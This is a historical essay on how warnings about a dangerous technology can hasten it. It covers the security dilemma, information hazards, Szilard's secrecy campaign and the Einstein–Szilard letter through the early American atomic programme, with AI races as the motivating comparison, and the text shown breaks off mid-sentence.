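# Fear of a technology as a reason to build it sooner: the historical precedents and the case of AI

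## How a warning can speed up what it warns against

People who warn about a dangerous technology usually hope to limit or delay it. Several times since the 1930s, such warnings may have had the opposite effect. Scientists, officials or analysts told a government that a weapon was possible and terrible, or that an enemy was close to having it, and the government built it. Belfield (2022) made this case about the atomic bomb and the intercontinental missile in *Are you really in a race?*. He worried that artificial intelligence (AI) would come next, with well-meaning experts persuading their own country to race when its rival was not racing.

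The usual example is the *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, in which Albert Einstein (1939) told Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might yield "extremely powerful bombs of a new type". Six years later the United States dropped two such bombs on Japanese cities. Nazi Germany, the country Einstein had pointed to, had none, and by Belfield's account its leaders had decided in 1942 against a full-scale effort. We can't tell from the order of events whether people who dreaded the bomb brought it about sooner than it would have come without them, because the discovery that uranium nuclei split and a world war also preceded the bomb.

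### Two kinds of warning

A *hazard warning* is a claim that a technology is dangerous whoever builds it. The obvious remedy is *restraint*, a decision not to develop the technology, or to delay, limit or give it up. A *rival warning* is a claim that an opponent may build a dangerous technology first. The obvious remedy is then to hurry, because restraint by one side alone looks like the worst possible policy.

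When people believe both that a weapon is dangerous and that a rival may build it, evidence of the danger strengthens the warning about the rival. The more terrible the weapon, the more frightening it is to be the side without one.

Einstein warned Roosevelt of both a hazard and a rival in one short letter. He wrote that a single bomb, carried by boat and exploded in a port, might destroy the whole port and some of the land around it. He also reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that scientists in Berlin were repeating American work on uranium. He did not claim that Germany was building a bomb, but left Roosevelt to draw that inference. He then asked for a trusted go-between for the administration and the physicists, a secure supply of ore, and money to "speed up the experimental work" in university laboratories. So he wanted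 at least the research to go faster, and any speedup that followed was not accidental. Someone who warns only of a hazard wants the work to slow down, so a different mechanism is needed to explain how such a warning can speed it up.

### Rival warnings and the security dilemma

Rival warnings arise from a trap that Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, called the *security dilemma*. When groups live side by side with no authority above them, each worries that another will attack or dominate it, so each gathers power. As one group grows stronger, the others feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which gives the first group new reason to worry. Herz considered a world of two blocs with atom bombs the dilemma's extreme form.

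Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that the circle does not need an aggressor, and used Rousseau's stag hunt to show why. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit gets a small meal, and the others get nothing. The hunters' aims do not conflict, because they all prefer the stag.

In an illustrative case, a share of the stag is worth 10, a rabbit 4 and going hungry 0. A hunter who thinks the others will stay with probability *p* expects 10*p* from staying and 4 from chasing the rabbit, so he stays only if *p* is above 0.4. Anything that lowers his estimate from 0.5 to 0.3 makes him chase the rabbit, even though nobody's wishes have changed.

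Jervis also observed that a hunter who voices his suspicion gives the others reason to expect that he will run. That makes them more likely to run, which makes running the sensible choice for him. In the same way, voicing a warning about a rival can make it come true.

Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. This adds to the trap between states, and it is what defines the security dilemma. A navy large enough to keep a country's own shipping lanes open can also close another country's. According to Jervis, leaders who overlook this fail to see that their own arms frighten others, and when the others arm in response, they take it as proof of hostile intent.

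How much a warning about a rival adds to the pressure to build depends on the weapon and on the consequences of being wrong. A state that could survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, which was far more powerful than the atomic bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country could survive even if the Soviets took the lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead meant almost certain catastrophe. The two camps could therefore look at the same intelligence and still disagree about the need to hurry.

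Whether an arms race levels off also depends on the balance between attack and defence. Suppose one side adds 100 units of arms. If the other can restore its safety with 50, and the first side answers that with 25, the additions shrink and the total levels off near 200. Jervis expected this kind of stability where defence has the advantage. If it takes 150 units to offset 100, the next replies are 225 and then about 338, and the race keeps growing. A state can also protect itself without alarming its neighbours if observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

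Warnings about a rival can still be true. Jervis argued that British leaders between the wars made the opposite error. They expected to see insecure neighbours, so they mistook Hitler for a man with limited grievances, and their policy "helped destroy Europe".

Belfield treats races begun by mistake as a special case of the security dilemma. The fit is a little loose, because in the dilemma two sides react to each other, whereas a mistaken warning can make one side race while the supposed competitor does nothing. The two are connected because, as Jervis points out, decision-makers respond to how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are. Belief in an opponent's lead, or *capability gap*, can therefore change budgets whether or not the lead exists.

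### Hazard warnings and the spread of attention

Hazard warnings can backfire even when no rival is involved. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguished detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ, from a bare idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. Well-equipped developers may need only the idea, because they can work out the details themselves. Proof that someone else has succeeded also helps them, because they then know that the effort can succeed.

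A public warning most closely resembles what Bostrom called an *attention hazard*, in which drawing attention to a potent danger increases the risk even when the facts are already published. A person who wants to do harm has too many possible methods to try them all, and most are poor. If his enemies hold conferences about defence against viruses, he learns that viruses deserve a closer look than most of the alternatives. The defenders' conclusions become more useful to him as they get better at finding their own worst weaknesses.

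Bostrom noted that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the idea is valuable.

This theory has two limits. Bostrom catalogued the ways information can do harm, but expressly left aside how common or serious those harms are. Showing that an attention hazard could have operated in some episode does not show that it did; that requires evidence that somebody took up the technology because of the warning. His definition also covers only true information. A false report that an enemy is about to finish a weapon may do great harm, but the security dilemma explains its effects better.

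The two mechanisms can also combine. When two hostile governments hear the same hazard warning, each knows that the other has heard it and can start to wonder what the other will do, even without a spy's report. A scientist may have said only that a weapon is possible and dreadful, but each government can infer a rival warning from that statement.

Hurrying may not even give a country the lead it wants. Bostrom imagined a country that is already far ahead but can keep its secrets for only about one generation of weapons. If it develops new generations faster, its enemy copies them faster too, and both end up with more destructive weapons while the gap stays at one generation. That gap would even shrink in years, from ten to five if new generations came every five years instead of every ten. Bostrom did not offer this as a general rule, and a country that is behind or only narrowly ahead may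 have good reason to press on.

### How much earlier

*Acceleration* is how much earlier a technology arrives than it would have without the warning. In symbols:

acceleration = counterfactual arrival date − actual arrival date

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without one event, such as a warning letter. If a weapon appeared in 1945 and would have appeared in 1950 without the warning, the acceleration is five years. A negative acceleration means the warning delayed the weapon.

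Nobody can observe the counterfactual date, so an honest estimate has to include the chance that the warning made no difference. Take a programme that brought a technology forward by five years. Suppose there is a 20% chance that one particular warning was decisive, in the sense that without it there would have been no programme, and an 80% chance that everything would have gone ahead on the same dates. The expected acceleration from the warning is

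0.2 × 5 years + 0.8 × 0 years = 1 year.

That one year is an average over two possible histories, one in which the warning gained five years and one in which it gained nothing.

Loose talk about famous letters often confuses the effect of a warning with the effect of the whole programme. Belfield thinks it plausible that the atomic scientists' advocacy and work brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, mainly because the United States would have found it hard to justify such spending in peacetime. The project took 0.4% of national output in its peak year. His estimate is a judgement, with no calculation behind it. Even if it is right, the decade reflects everything those scientists did over several years. If a letter had a one-in-ten chance of having been decisive, it would account for one expected year of that decade.

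We also can't add up the accelerations of several warnings to get their combined effect. Suppose two warnings reached a president, and without them the technology would have come five years later. If either warning alone would have persuaded him, removing one changes nothing, so each has an acceleration of zero. If he needed to hear both, removing either one would have caused the whole delay, so each has an acceleration of five years.

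How much people sped up a technology is also a separate question from whether they deserve blame for it. Belfield writes that the atomic scientists were arguably right, given what they knew, to work on a bomb that might deter a Nazi one. One commenter on his essay went further, arguing that under real uncertainty, a small chance of Hitler getting the bomb first could outweigh a large chance of having hurried for nothing.

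### Three questions for each episode

To tell a warning that sped up a technology from one that merely preceded it, three questions need an answer:

1. Did the warning reach people who could act?
2. Did they act because of it?
3. Would another cause soon have had the same effect?

Delivery is usually the easiest to establish, because it leaves written records. The National Archives hold the *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt* (1939) among the president's files. According to their description, the economist Alexander Sachs handed it to Roosevelt in person on 11 October 1939.

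Motive is much harder to establish. Officials cite warnings in support of things they already wanted, and politicians use them against opponents. Belfield notes that it remains unclear how far John F. Kennedy believed in the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles, and how far he found it useful for attacking the Republicans. A decision-maker's change of course after hearing a warning is better evidence that it influenced him than a speech in which he quotes it. Memory also distorts the evidence, since people recall the warnings that ended in a weapon better than those that ended in nothing.

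The strongest reason to reduce a large estimate of a warning's effect is that something else might have started the programme anyway. Even a warning that undoubtedly set off a programme may have brought it forward by only a few months, if a second report was already on its way. The effect is therefore better described by a range of possible delays than as "decisive" or "irrelevant". For example, without the warning there might have been a 60% chance that another trigger would start the programme six months later, a 30% chance of a two-year delay and a 10% chance of a five-year delay. The expected acceleration would then be 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.4 years, of which 1.1 years come from the two less likely outcomes.

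The answers can differ between starting a programme, speeding it up and deploying its product, which are separate decisions, often made by separate people. Starting a year earlier may also bring the technology forward by less than a year. For example, if a team that starts now needs five years, and a team that starts a year later needs four and a half because it can learn from what others have published in the meantime, the early start gains only six months.

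Belfield argues that the missile-gap scare brought forward the development and stockpiling of intercontinental missiles by around five years. By his timeline, though, the United States had already made a first, failed test in June 1957, five months before the official report that he identifies with the claim of a gap. That report therefore cannot have started the American missile programme, but it may well have changed how quickly the country deployed missiles and how many it built.

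The fear that starts a programme may explain little of what comes later. Belfield points out that the American build-up continued after officials learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles in place.

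## Fiction, the chain reaction and the attempt to keep it secret, 1901 to 1939

Scientists warned about atomic explosives more than thirty years before any government tried to make them. In 1901 the chemist Frederick Soddy and the physicist Ernest Rutherford began to study radioactivity together at McGill University. Atoms of elements such as radium break down slowly, and each one gives off far more energy than it could in any chemical reaction. By 1903 Soddy was calling the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that perhaps needed only a suitable detonator. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) credit him in *Nuclear Fission* with first drawing public attention to the dangers of the new science. Pierre Curie said in his Nobel lecture of 1905 that radium could become very dangerous in criminal hands. In 1911 the chemist William Ramsay imagined the explosion that would result if radium released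 its energy as fast as guncotton does.

All of these were hazard warnings that mentioned no rival. No government built anything because of them, and nobody knew how to begin. Soddy himself pointed out that radioactive atoms, unlike the molecules in a chemical explosive, did not set each other off when they broke up.

H. G. Wells imagined a way to release atomic energy in his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), which he dedicated to Soddy's book *The Interpretation of Radium*. In a passage that the blog The Technium quotes, a scientist named Holsten breaks up the atoms in a speck of bismuth in 1933. Atomic industry follows, then a world war in 1956 in which atomic bombs destroy the major cities, and then a world government. Wells's scientists release the energy by making atoms decay faster, not through a chain reaction. His bombs go on erupting for weeks because their explosive takes seventeen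 days to give up half its energy. Rutherford told an American audience in April 1914 that human control of the decay rate "does not at present seem at all promising".

### The idea of September 1933

Rutherford still held this view on 11 September 1933, when he told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked to atoms for useful power was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin that spring, read about the speech in a London newspaper. In *Reminiscences* (1968), Szilard recalled that he thought about it as he walked the streets, and that the answer came to him as he crossed Southampton Row.

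The nucleus, an atom's dense core, has a positive charge that repels other positive particles. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had identified the year before, have no charge and can enter it. Szilard reasoned that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it would sustain a *chain reaction*, in which each split nucleus releases neutrons that split more nuclei.

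A kilogram of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that later went into the Hiroshima bomb, holds about 2.6 × 10²⁴ nuclei. Suppose that one nucleus splits and releases two neutrons, and that each neutron splits another nucleus. The number of splits then doubles at every step, and after 81 doublings it reaches

2⁸¹ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴,

or roughly the whole kilogram. At about ten nanoseconds (billionths of a second) per doubling, this takes 810 nanoseconds, less than a millionth of a second. The last ten doublings release about 99.9% of the energy.

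A real bomb blows itself apart before all its nuclei can split, and a real lump of uranium wastes neutrons. Some escape through the surface, and nuclei absorb others without splitting. The reaction keeps going only if, on average, at least one neutron from each split causes another. If the average is 0.9, a burst of neutrons shrinks to about one five-thousandth of its size in 81 steps. Larger lumps lose a smaller share of their neutrons through the surface, so the reaction dies out only in lumps below a minimum size, the *critical mass*. Szilard thought his 1934 patent application was the first document to develop that concept.

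### What Szilard owed to Wells

Szilard's own account does not support the idea that Wells inspired him, despite the coincidence of dates. He read the novel in Berlin in 1932 and was greatly impressed, but he took it for fiction and did not ask himself whether such things could happen. He also could not have copied the mechanism, because the novel contains neither neutrons nor a chain reaction.

Wells may have done more to give Szilard a reason to look for a chain reaction. Herbert Anderson, who later worked with Szilard as a graduate student at Columbia University, wrote in *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard* (1974) that reading Wells had prepared Szilard to invent the chain reaction, though he called this explanation incomplete. *Moonshine*, the opening chapter of Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, describes Szilard as a man whose deepest ambition was to save the world and who had read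 Wells's political tract *The Open Conspiracy* in 1928. Szilard recalled a 1932 conversation with Otto Mandl, who held the German rights to Wells's books. Mandl believed that only a great effort to leave the earth could cure mankind of war. Szilard replied that if he ever came to agree, he would probably go into nuclear physics, because only atomic energy could take people out of the solar system.

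But Szilard also said that neither the novel nor the conversation was on his mind when he read Rutherford's speech. The immediate spur was an expert's claim that atomic energy could not be harnessed. The novel probably mattered more later, when he was trying to interest other people. In 1934 he sent a few pages of it to the industrialist Hugo Hirst and suggested that writers might have forecast the industrial uses of physics better than scientists had.

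In his recollections, Szilard links Wells most firmly to his decision to keep his patent secret. He did not want anyone to read it because he understood what a chain reaction would mean, "and I knew it because I had read H. G. Wells". British law let an inventor keep a patent secret only by assigning it to the government, so he assigned it to the Admiralty, which ran the navy. According to Restricted Data, the blog of the historian Alex Wellerstein, Szilard applied for the patent in June 1934, the Patent Office accepted it in March 1936, and it was not published until September 1949.

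Wellerstein doubts that concealment was the main purpose of the secret patent. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), he explains it as a way to get British military and technical experts to look at the idea, in the hope that they would pay for research. Szilard may well have wanted both, since asking officials to keep an idea secret also suggests to them that it is valuable. Letters from 1935, which Weart found for *Scientists with a secret* (1976), show that Szilard wanted secrecy at the time and did not just claim so in old age. He proposed to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. He told another professor that this would take something like a conspiracy of scientists. The word may echo Wells's tract, although Wells wanted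 his conspirators to work in the open.

### What the novel could have accelerated

If Szilard had never read Wells, or had never thought of the chain reaction, physicists would have lost very little time. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, reports that the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same idea independently in 1934. Landau didn't publish it, but mentioned it to Rudolf Peierls, who later helped bring atomic weapons to the British government's attention. Szilard and Landau are the only people known to have thought of it before 1939, and neither could use it, because nobody knew of an element that would sustain a chain reaction.

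Szilard searched for an element that could sustain a chain reaction. He suspected beryllium, because its nucleus seemed heavy enough to break apart, until physicists found that they had been using a wrong figure for the mass of helium. He asked the chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann for £2,000 to test all 92 known elements, but Weizmann could not raise the money. On 21 December 1938 Szilard gave up and asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. By Anderson's dating, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered the fission of uranium in Berlin the next day.

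Hahn and Strassmann had bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Meitner and Frisch (1939), in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*, explained that the nucleus had split into two large pieces and released a great deal of energy. Heavy nuclei hold more neutrons in proportion to their charge than lighter ones do, so the pieces were likely to shed some. Once the news was out, Enrico Fermi in New York, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California all saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. Szilard's idea therefore sped things up by a few weeks at most, and probably not at all.

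The novel could have made a much larger difference by leading someone to fission sooner. Fermi's team in Rome had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it, and *On the belated discovery of fission* (Pearson, 2015) argues that the delay probably altered history. Szilard's 1934 patent application named uranium among the unstable elements that might work, and a patient assistant testing the elements with £2,000 worth of apparatus would eventually have reached it. Wellerstein is unsure that the search would have succeeded. Szilard expected a nucleus to lose a neutron or two, not to break in half, and he was better at theory than at experiments. Szilard never got the money for the search, so the novel did not bring the discovery forward, though it might have done so by several years. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, he was later glad that he had not begun the search in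 Britain, because Germany might then have built the bomb first.

### The campaign of 1939

Szilard heard about fission in January 1939 from Eugene Wigner, a fellow Hungarian at Princeton, and he recalled that everything Wells had predicted "appeared suddenly real to me". He wanted to reach Fermi and Joliot-Curie before they published anything about neutrons, but he caught a fever after going out in the rain without overshoes and spent a week or more in bed. In the meantime, Fermi raised the possibility that fission releases neutrons at a meeting in Washington on 26 January.

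When Szilard's request for silence reached him, Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard and Isidor Rabi, a colleague at Columbia, went to ask him why. Fermi said a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10%, and Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if people may die of it. Szilard thought both he and Fermi were trying to be cautious, but that Fermi took caution to mean playing down the possibility, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and preparing for it.

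On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that a chain reaction might lead to bombs, and that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject. He weakened the appeal by presenting the letter as background to a cable he might send later. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris and mentioned his work on fission, but said nothing about secrecy. No cable came, and the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the plan.

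Szilard was trying to find out whether uranium fission released neutrons that could sustain a chain reaction, which would give physicists a reason for secrecy. With $2,000 borrowed from a friend he rented a gram of radium, and on 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn put uranium next to it at Columbia. Radium inside a block of beryllium produces slow neutrons, so any fast neutrons in the detector had to come from fission. The two men detected fast neutrons within an afternoon. Fermi's group confirmed the result by a different method, and the Columbia physicists estimated about two neutrons per fission (the true average is about 2.5). They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and the physicist Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to hold the papers back.

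By then Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski had reported in *Nature*, on 18 March, that fission releases neutrons. They had not reported how many, and without that number nobody could judge whether a chain reaction would work. Fermi thought there was no longer any secret to keep, but Szilard thought the number was still worth hiding. At the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban a detailed plan. Under the plan, physicists would keep sending papers to journals to prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised support. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted the plan could work but went along with it.

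The French replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported that a Washington laboratory had detected neutrons. They had misunderstood the report. The Washington group had seen only delayed neutrons, which emerge seconds after fission and are too few to sustain a chain reaction. Weart pieced together the French group's other reasons from their later recollections. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle. He and his colleagues could hardly believe that everyone would keep a pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. If others published first, the French might lose the funds they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany, and they thought a bomb was many years away, since physicists then pictured it as tons of natural uranium.

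George Pegram, the physicist who had to decide for Columbia, then let the American papers appear as well. According to Szilard, a misunderstanding helped persuade Pegram. Rabi had discovered that a physicist in Illinois knew the results and concluded that they were already common knowledge, but Szilard had told the man in confidence.

### The second Paris paper and the German project

On 22 April *Nature* printed the Paris team's estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The figure was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain George Thomson decided to warn the government and to start experiments. In Germany Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth independently wrote to the War Office that the first country to use the new explosive would have an unsurpassable advantage.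 On 29 April German scientists and officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a War Office project followed immediately. Weart thinks the French work may also have prompted Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences.

Given the timing, the paper almost certainly set off the German letters. It is less clear how long the Germans would have waited without it. They already knew about fission and, since March, about the neutrons, and Szilard reckoned that his own experiment took only an hour or two once the apparatus was ready. But few laboratories had such apparatus, and scientists in Germany, France and Britain stopped publishing on fission after war began in September 1939, so a pact that lasted five months might have kept the number out of European journals altogether. It seems plausible that this would have delayed the German start by some months,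 though there is not enough evidence for a firm figure.

The campaign could also have been an attention hazard, because Szilard's letter to Joliot-Curie spelled out the possibility of bombs. But the letter cannot have started the Paris team's fission experiments, which had begun in late January, before he wrote it.

Szilard went on pressing for silence into 1940 and had a few important successes. He helped keep Fermi's measurement of carbon unpublished, which showed that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and that graphite is therefore suitable for a nuclear reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong and gave up on graphite, and Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might have changed the course of the war. Ord's history casts some doubt on this, because Soviet physicists published the properties of graphite that same year and the countries that needed the result seem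 to have overlooked it, though a paper by Fermi would probably have found more readers. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that suggested a route to a plutonium bomb, but by Ord's dating the Germans worked out the idea independently about two months later.

Katja Grace assessed the whole effort in 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies risks from AI. MIRI's *New report* summarises her conclusions and notes that they were not separately vetted. She concluded that the patent neither hid the idea nor won the military's attention. She judged the later campaign more successful, because it kept many sensitive results out of print and encouraged other physicists to withhold theirs. She thought it probably slowed the German project "in expectation", but that this may not have mattered much, because the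 Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Szilard's hazard warning therefore slowed the German project slightly, if it affected it at all.

Fear of a German bomb also pushed Szilard in the opposite direction, toward building one. In a recollection published by the American Institute of Physics, he said that Wells had made him aware of the dangers, but that something had to be done in case the Germans got the bomb first. By July 1939 his calculations for a uranium-graphite reactor looked promising, and he and Wigner had begun to worry that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. They drove out to Long Island to ask Einstein to warn the Belgians, and the plan they made there grew into the letter to Roosevelt.

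## The Einstein–Szilard letter and the American decision to build the bomb, 1939 to 1941

Szilard and Wigner originally went to Einstein about Belgium, because he knew the Belgian queen, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017). Einstein was unwilling to approach her directly, but he dictated a draft letter to the Belgian ambassador. Szilard then met Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of Roosevelt, who promised to deliver a statement to the president in person. Szilard turned the Belgian draft into a letter to Roosevelt, went back to Long Island with Teller on 30 July 1939 to discuss it with Einstein, and sent Sachs the final version on 15 August.

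### What Einstein asked for and what Roosevelt heard

In the *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939), Einstein proposed a go-between who might work unofficially. Private donors would pay for faster experiments, "if such funds be required", and industrial laboratories might lend equipment. He did not ask for a government budget, a weapons laboratory or a factory. This was much less than the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bomb, which Belfield's timeline in *Are you really in a race?* describes the letter as advocating. Einstein thought a chain reaction almost certain in the near future but bombs "much less certain", and he warned that they might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry.

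The outbreak of war in Europe kept Sachs from seeing Roosevelt until 11 October. He gave his own summary of the letter instead of reading it out, beginning with nuclear power and medicine and ending with bombs. Roosevelt replied, "What you are after is to see the Nazis don't blow us up," and told his aide, General Edwin Watson, that this required action.

Officials had already heard about fission by then. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's official account, released in August 1945, dates the first approach to March 1939, when Pegram telephoned the Navy Department and arranged for Fermi to speak to its representatives. The Navy asked Fermi to keep it informed and did nothing more. Wellerstein (2014) adds in *A bomb without Einstein?* that Roosevelt himself had heard of fission before Sachs came. Sachs, unlike Fermi, obtained an order from the president.

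### The Uranium Committee

Roosevelt appointed a three-member Advisory Committee on Uranium. Lyman Briggs, the director of the government's Bureau of Standards, was chairman, and the Army and Navy each supplied an ordnance officer. The committee first met on 21 October 1939, with Sachs, Szilard, Wigner and Teller among the guests. Fermi stayed away because of a quarrel with the Navy, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

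On 1 November the committee told Roosevelt that both atomic power and an atomic bomb were possible. It recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide so that physicists could measure how many neutrons carbon absorbs. A graphite reactor works only if the carbon slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. In *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*, Szilard (1939) had already proposed a much larger experiment to Briggs, using a pile of about 100 metric tons of graphite, some four metres in each direction, with 10 to 20 tons of uranium oxide embedded in it. He admitted that nobody could predict whether it would work.

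The first government money, $6,000 from the Army and Navy, appears in a memorandum of 20 February 1940. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* connects the funding with the importance officials attached to the experiments Fermi and Szilard were already running at Columbia. By November the physicists had spent about $3,200 of it on graphite and cadmium.

Einstein wrote again on 7 March 1940, in a letter included in the collection *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997). He reported that German uranium research had become very secret and had spread to a second institute in Berlin, which the government had taken over. He also mentioned that Szilard would soon publish a method for setting up a chain reaction unless someone held up the paper. On 25 April he called for work "with greater speed and on a larger scale" and supported Sachs's idea of a nonprofit body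 to raise the money.

These warnings about Germany had little effect on spending. When the committee met again on 28 April, its members knew that a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was working on uranium. They seem to have agreed that the Americans should push harder, but made no definite recommendation because the Columbia group would soon finish measuring carbon. The result came within weeks and favoured graphite. In June an advisory group suggested spending $40,000 on measurements and $100,000 on materials for a larger experiment.

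That same month Roosevelt put the committee under the new National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), which the engineer Vannevar Bush ran to organise military science. Columbia signed its $40,000 contract on 8 November 1940. By November 1941 the NDRC had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000, while its budget for radar research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Radiation Laboratory was several million dollars.

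The committee moved slowly partly for scientific reasons. In Wellerstein's account, it had concluded by early 1941 that bombs were feasible in theory but unlikely to be built soon. Its members saw no great threat from a German programme because they did not believe anyone could build a bomb in time, not because they ignored Einstein's warning.

### A pound or two of uranium

Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, which is extremely laborious to separate because it is chemically identical to the rest. The cost of a uranium bomb therefore depends mainly on the critical mass and the cost of separating each kilogram. In 1939 both seemed far too high. The French physicist Francis Perrin published an estimate of 44 tons for the critical mass, or 13 tons with a surrounding layer to reflect escaping neutrons back. Niels Bohr said that making a bomb would mean turning the United States into "one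 huge factory".

In February 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, estimated the critical mass of nearly pure uranium-235 for fast neutrons, the ones that come straight out of a fission. Other physicists had concentrated on slow neutrons, which uranium-235 captures more readily. Slow neutrons are useless for a bomb because they take so long to reach the next nucleus that the heat drives the uranium apart before much of it has split. Frisch and Peierls put the critical mass for fast neutrons at a pound or two. Uranium is so dense that this would make a ball about the size of a golf ball.

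Their answer was far too low, and the geometry helps explain how such estimates could go so wrong. Suppose that nuclei are only half as likely to stop a passing neutron as a physicist assumes. Neutrons then travel twice as far on average before they hit anything, so the ball has to be twice as wide to keep enough of them inside. Its volume and mass go up by

2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

A threefold error in the same direction multiplies the mass by 27. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kg of uranium, about 80% of it uranium-235. Ord says this was more than twice what the design needed, but even the minimum was many times a pound or two.

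Frisch and Peierls wrote a secret memorandum to the British government instead of publishing. The government set up a committee, code-named MAUD, to examine the idea. The MAUD scientists finished their report in July 1941. They estimated that 10 kg of uranium-235 would make a bomb equal to 3,600 tons of TNT, and that a plant able to supply ten bombs a year would cost $20 million. The explosive force turned out to be about four times their estimate. The American uranium plants cost more than 40 times what they had calculated, and each bomb cost about 70 times as much to produce.

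The British were right that a weapon could be built within a few years, but only a country able to spend far more than they estimated could build one. Their low estimate probably helped their case, because a government that had put $300,000 into uranium research could readily consider a $20 million plant but might well have hesitated over one costing $870 million.

### Oliphant, Bush and October 1941

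Briggs received the British report and filed it away. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States in the summer of 1941 to find out why nobody had answered, and discovered that the American scientists had not seen the report. He took the results to Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, who began to lobby for a larger effort. Szilard said after the war that if Congress knew the true history, it would create a medal for "meddling foreigners", and that Oliphant would be the first to receive it.

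This story is slightly too simple, because Briggs was not the only channel for the British findings. Smyth records that Bush and his deputy, James Conant, informally saw British opinions that summer, including a first draft of the report. The official version reached Conant on 3 October. If Oliphant had stayed at home, Bush would still have had the British conclusions within weeks, but he might have lacked pressure from American physicists he trusted. Ord lists Bush, alongside Briggs, among those who had been holding the programme back, while Wellerstein told Grace that Bush was probably the most important person in getting the Manhattan Project started. Both may be fair, since Bush seems to have changed his mind that autumn.

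American evidence increasingly supported the same conclusion. Briggs had asked for an outside review in the spring, and the National Academy of Sciences had appointed a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton that included Lawrence. Its first report led to a grant of $267,000 in July. By September, new measurements on uranium-235 and growing confidence that it could be separated had led Compton and Lawrence to propose another report. The Academy's reviews were not fully independent of the British ones, since Oliphant had spoken to Lawrence, though Smyth calls them independent because the Academy's committee never received the British report.

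Roosevelt made his decision four weeks before Compton submitted this last review. Bush put the question to him and Vice-President Henry Wallace on 9 October 1941, according to Belfield, six days after the official British report arrived. Bush summarised the British views and explained how uncertain the predictions were. Roosevelt agreed to broaden the work, reorganise it, pay for it from a special source and exchange all information with Britain. He also confined discussion of policy to six people, of whom only Bush and Conant came from the scientific side, so the physicists who had pressed for the project had no say in its purpose.

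This was a decision to find out quickly, and not yet a decision to build factories. Bush announced the reorganisation just before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December, so America's entry into the war cannot explain it, though the war certainly made the later spending easier. The production effort started in the second half of 1942, when the Army took over, and Ord dates the full commitment to that September, when General Leslie Groves became its head. The money shows how different the stages were:

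| Period or date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| February 1940 | $6,000 | First Army and Navy money for materials |
| November 1940 | $40,000 | Contract with Columbia |
| By November 1941 | About $300,000 | Sixteen approved projects, in total |
| Before September 1942 | About $15 million | All American spending before full commitment |
| September 1942 to August 1945 | About $1.8 billion | The Manhattan Project |

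The last two amounts, which Ord took from Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's history, differ by a factor of 120. Even the $15 million was mostly spent in the months after Roosevelt's talk with Bush, if the approvals up to November 1941 are a fair guide to earlier spending.

Ord gives two conflicting figures for the share of national output at the peak, a two-thousandth (0.05%) in one place and 0.4% in another. Only the larger fits his accounts. He puts the total cost at about 0.75% of American output in 1944, and 51% of the spending fell in that year:

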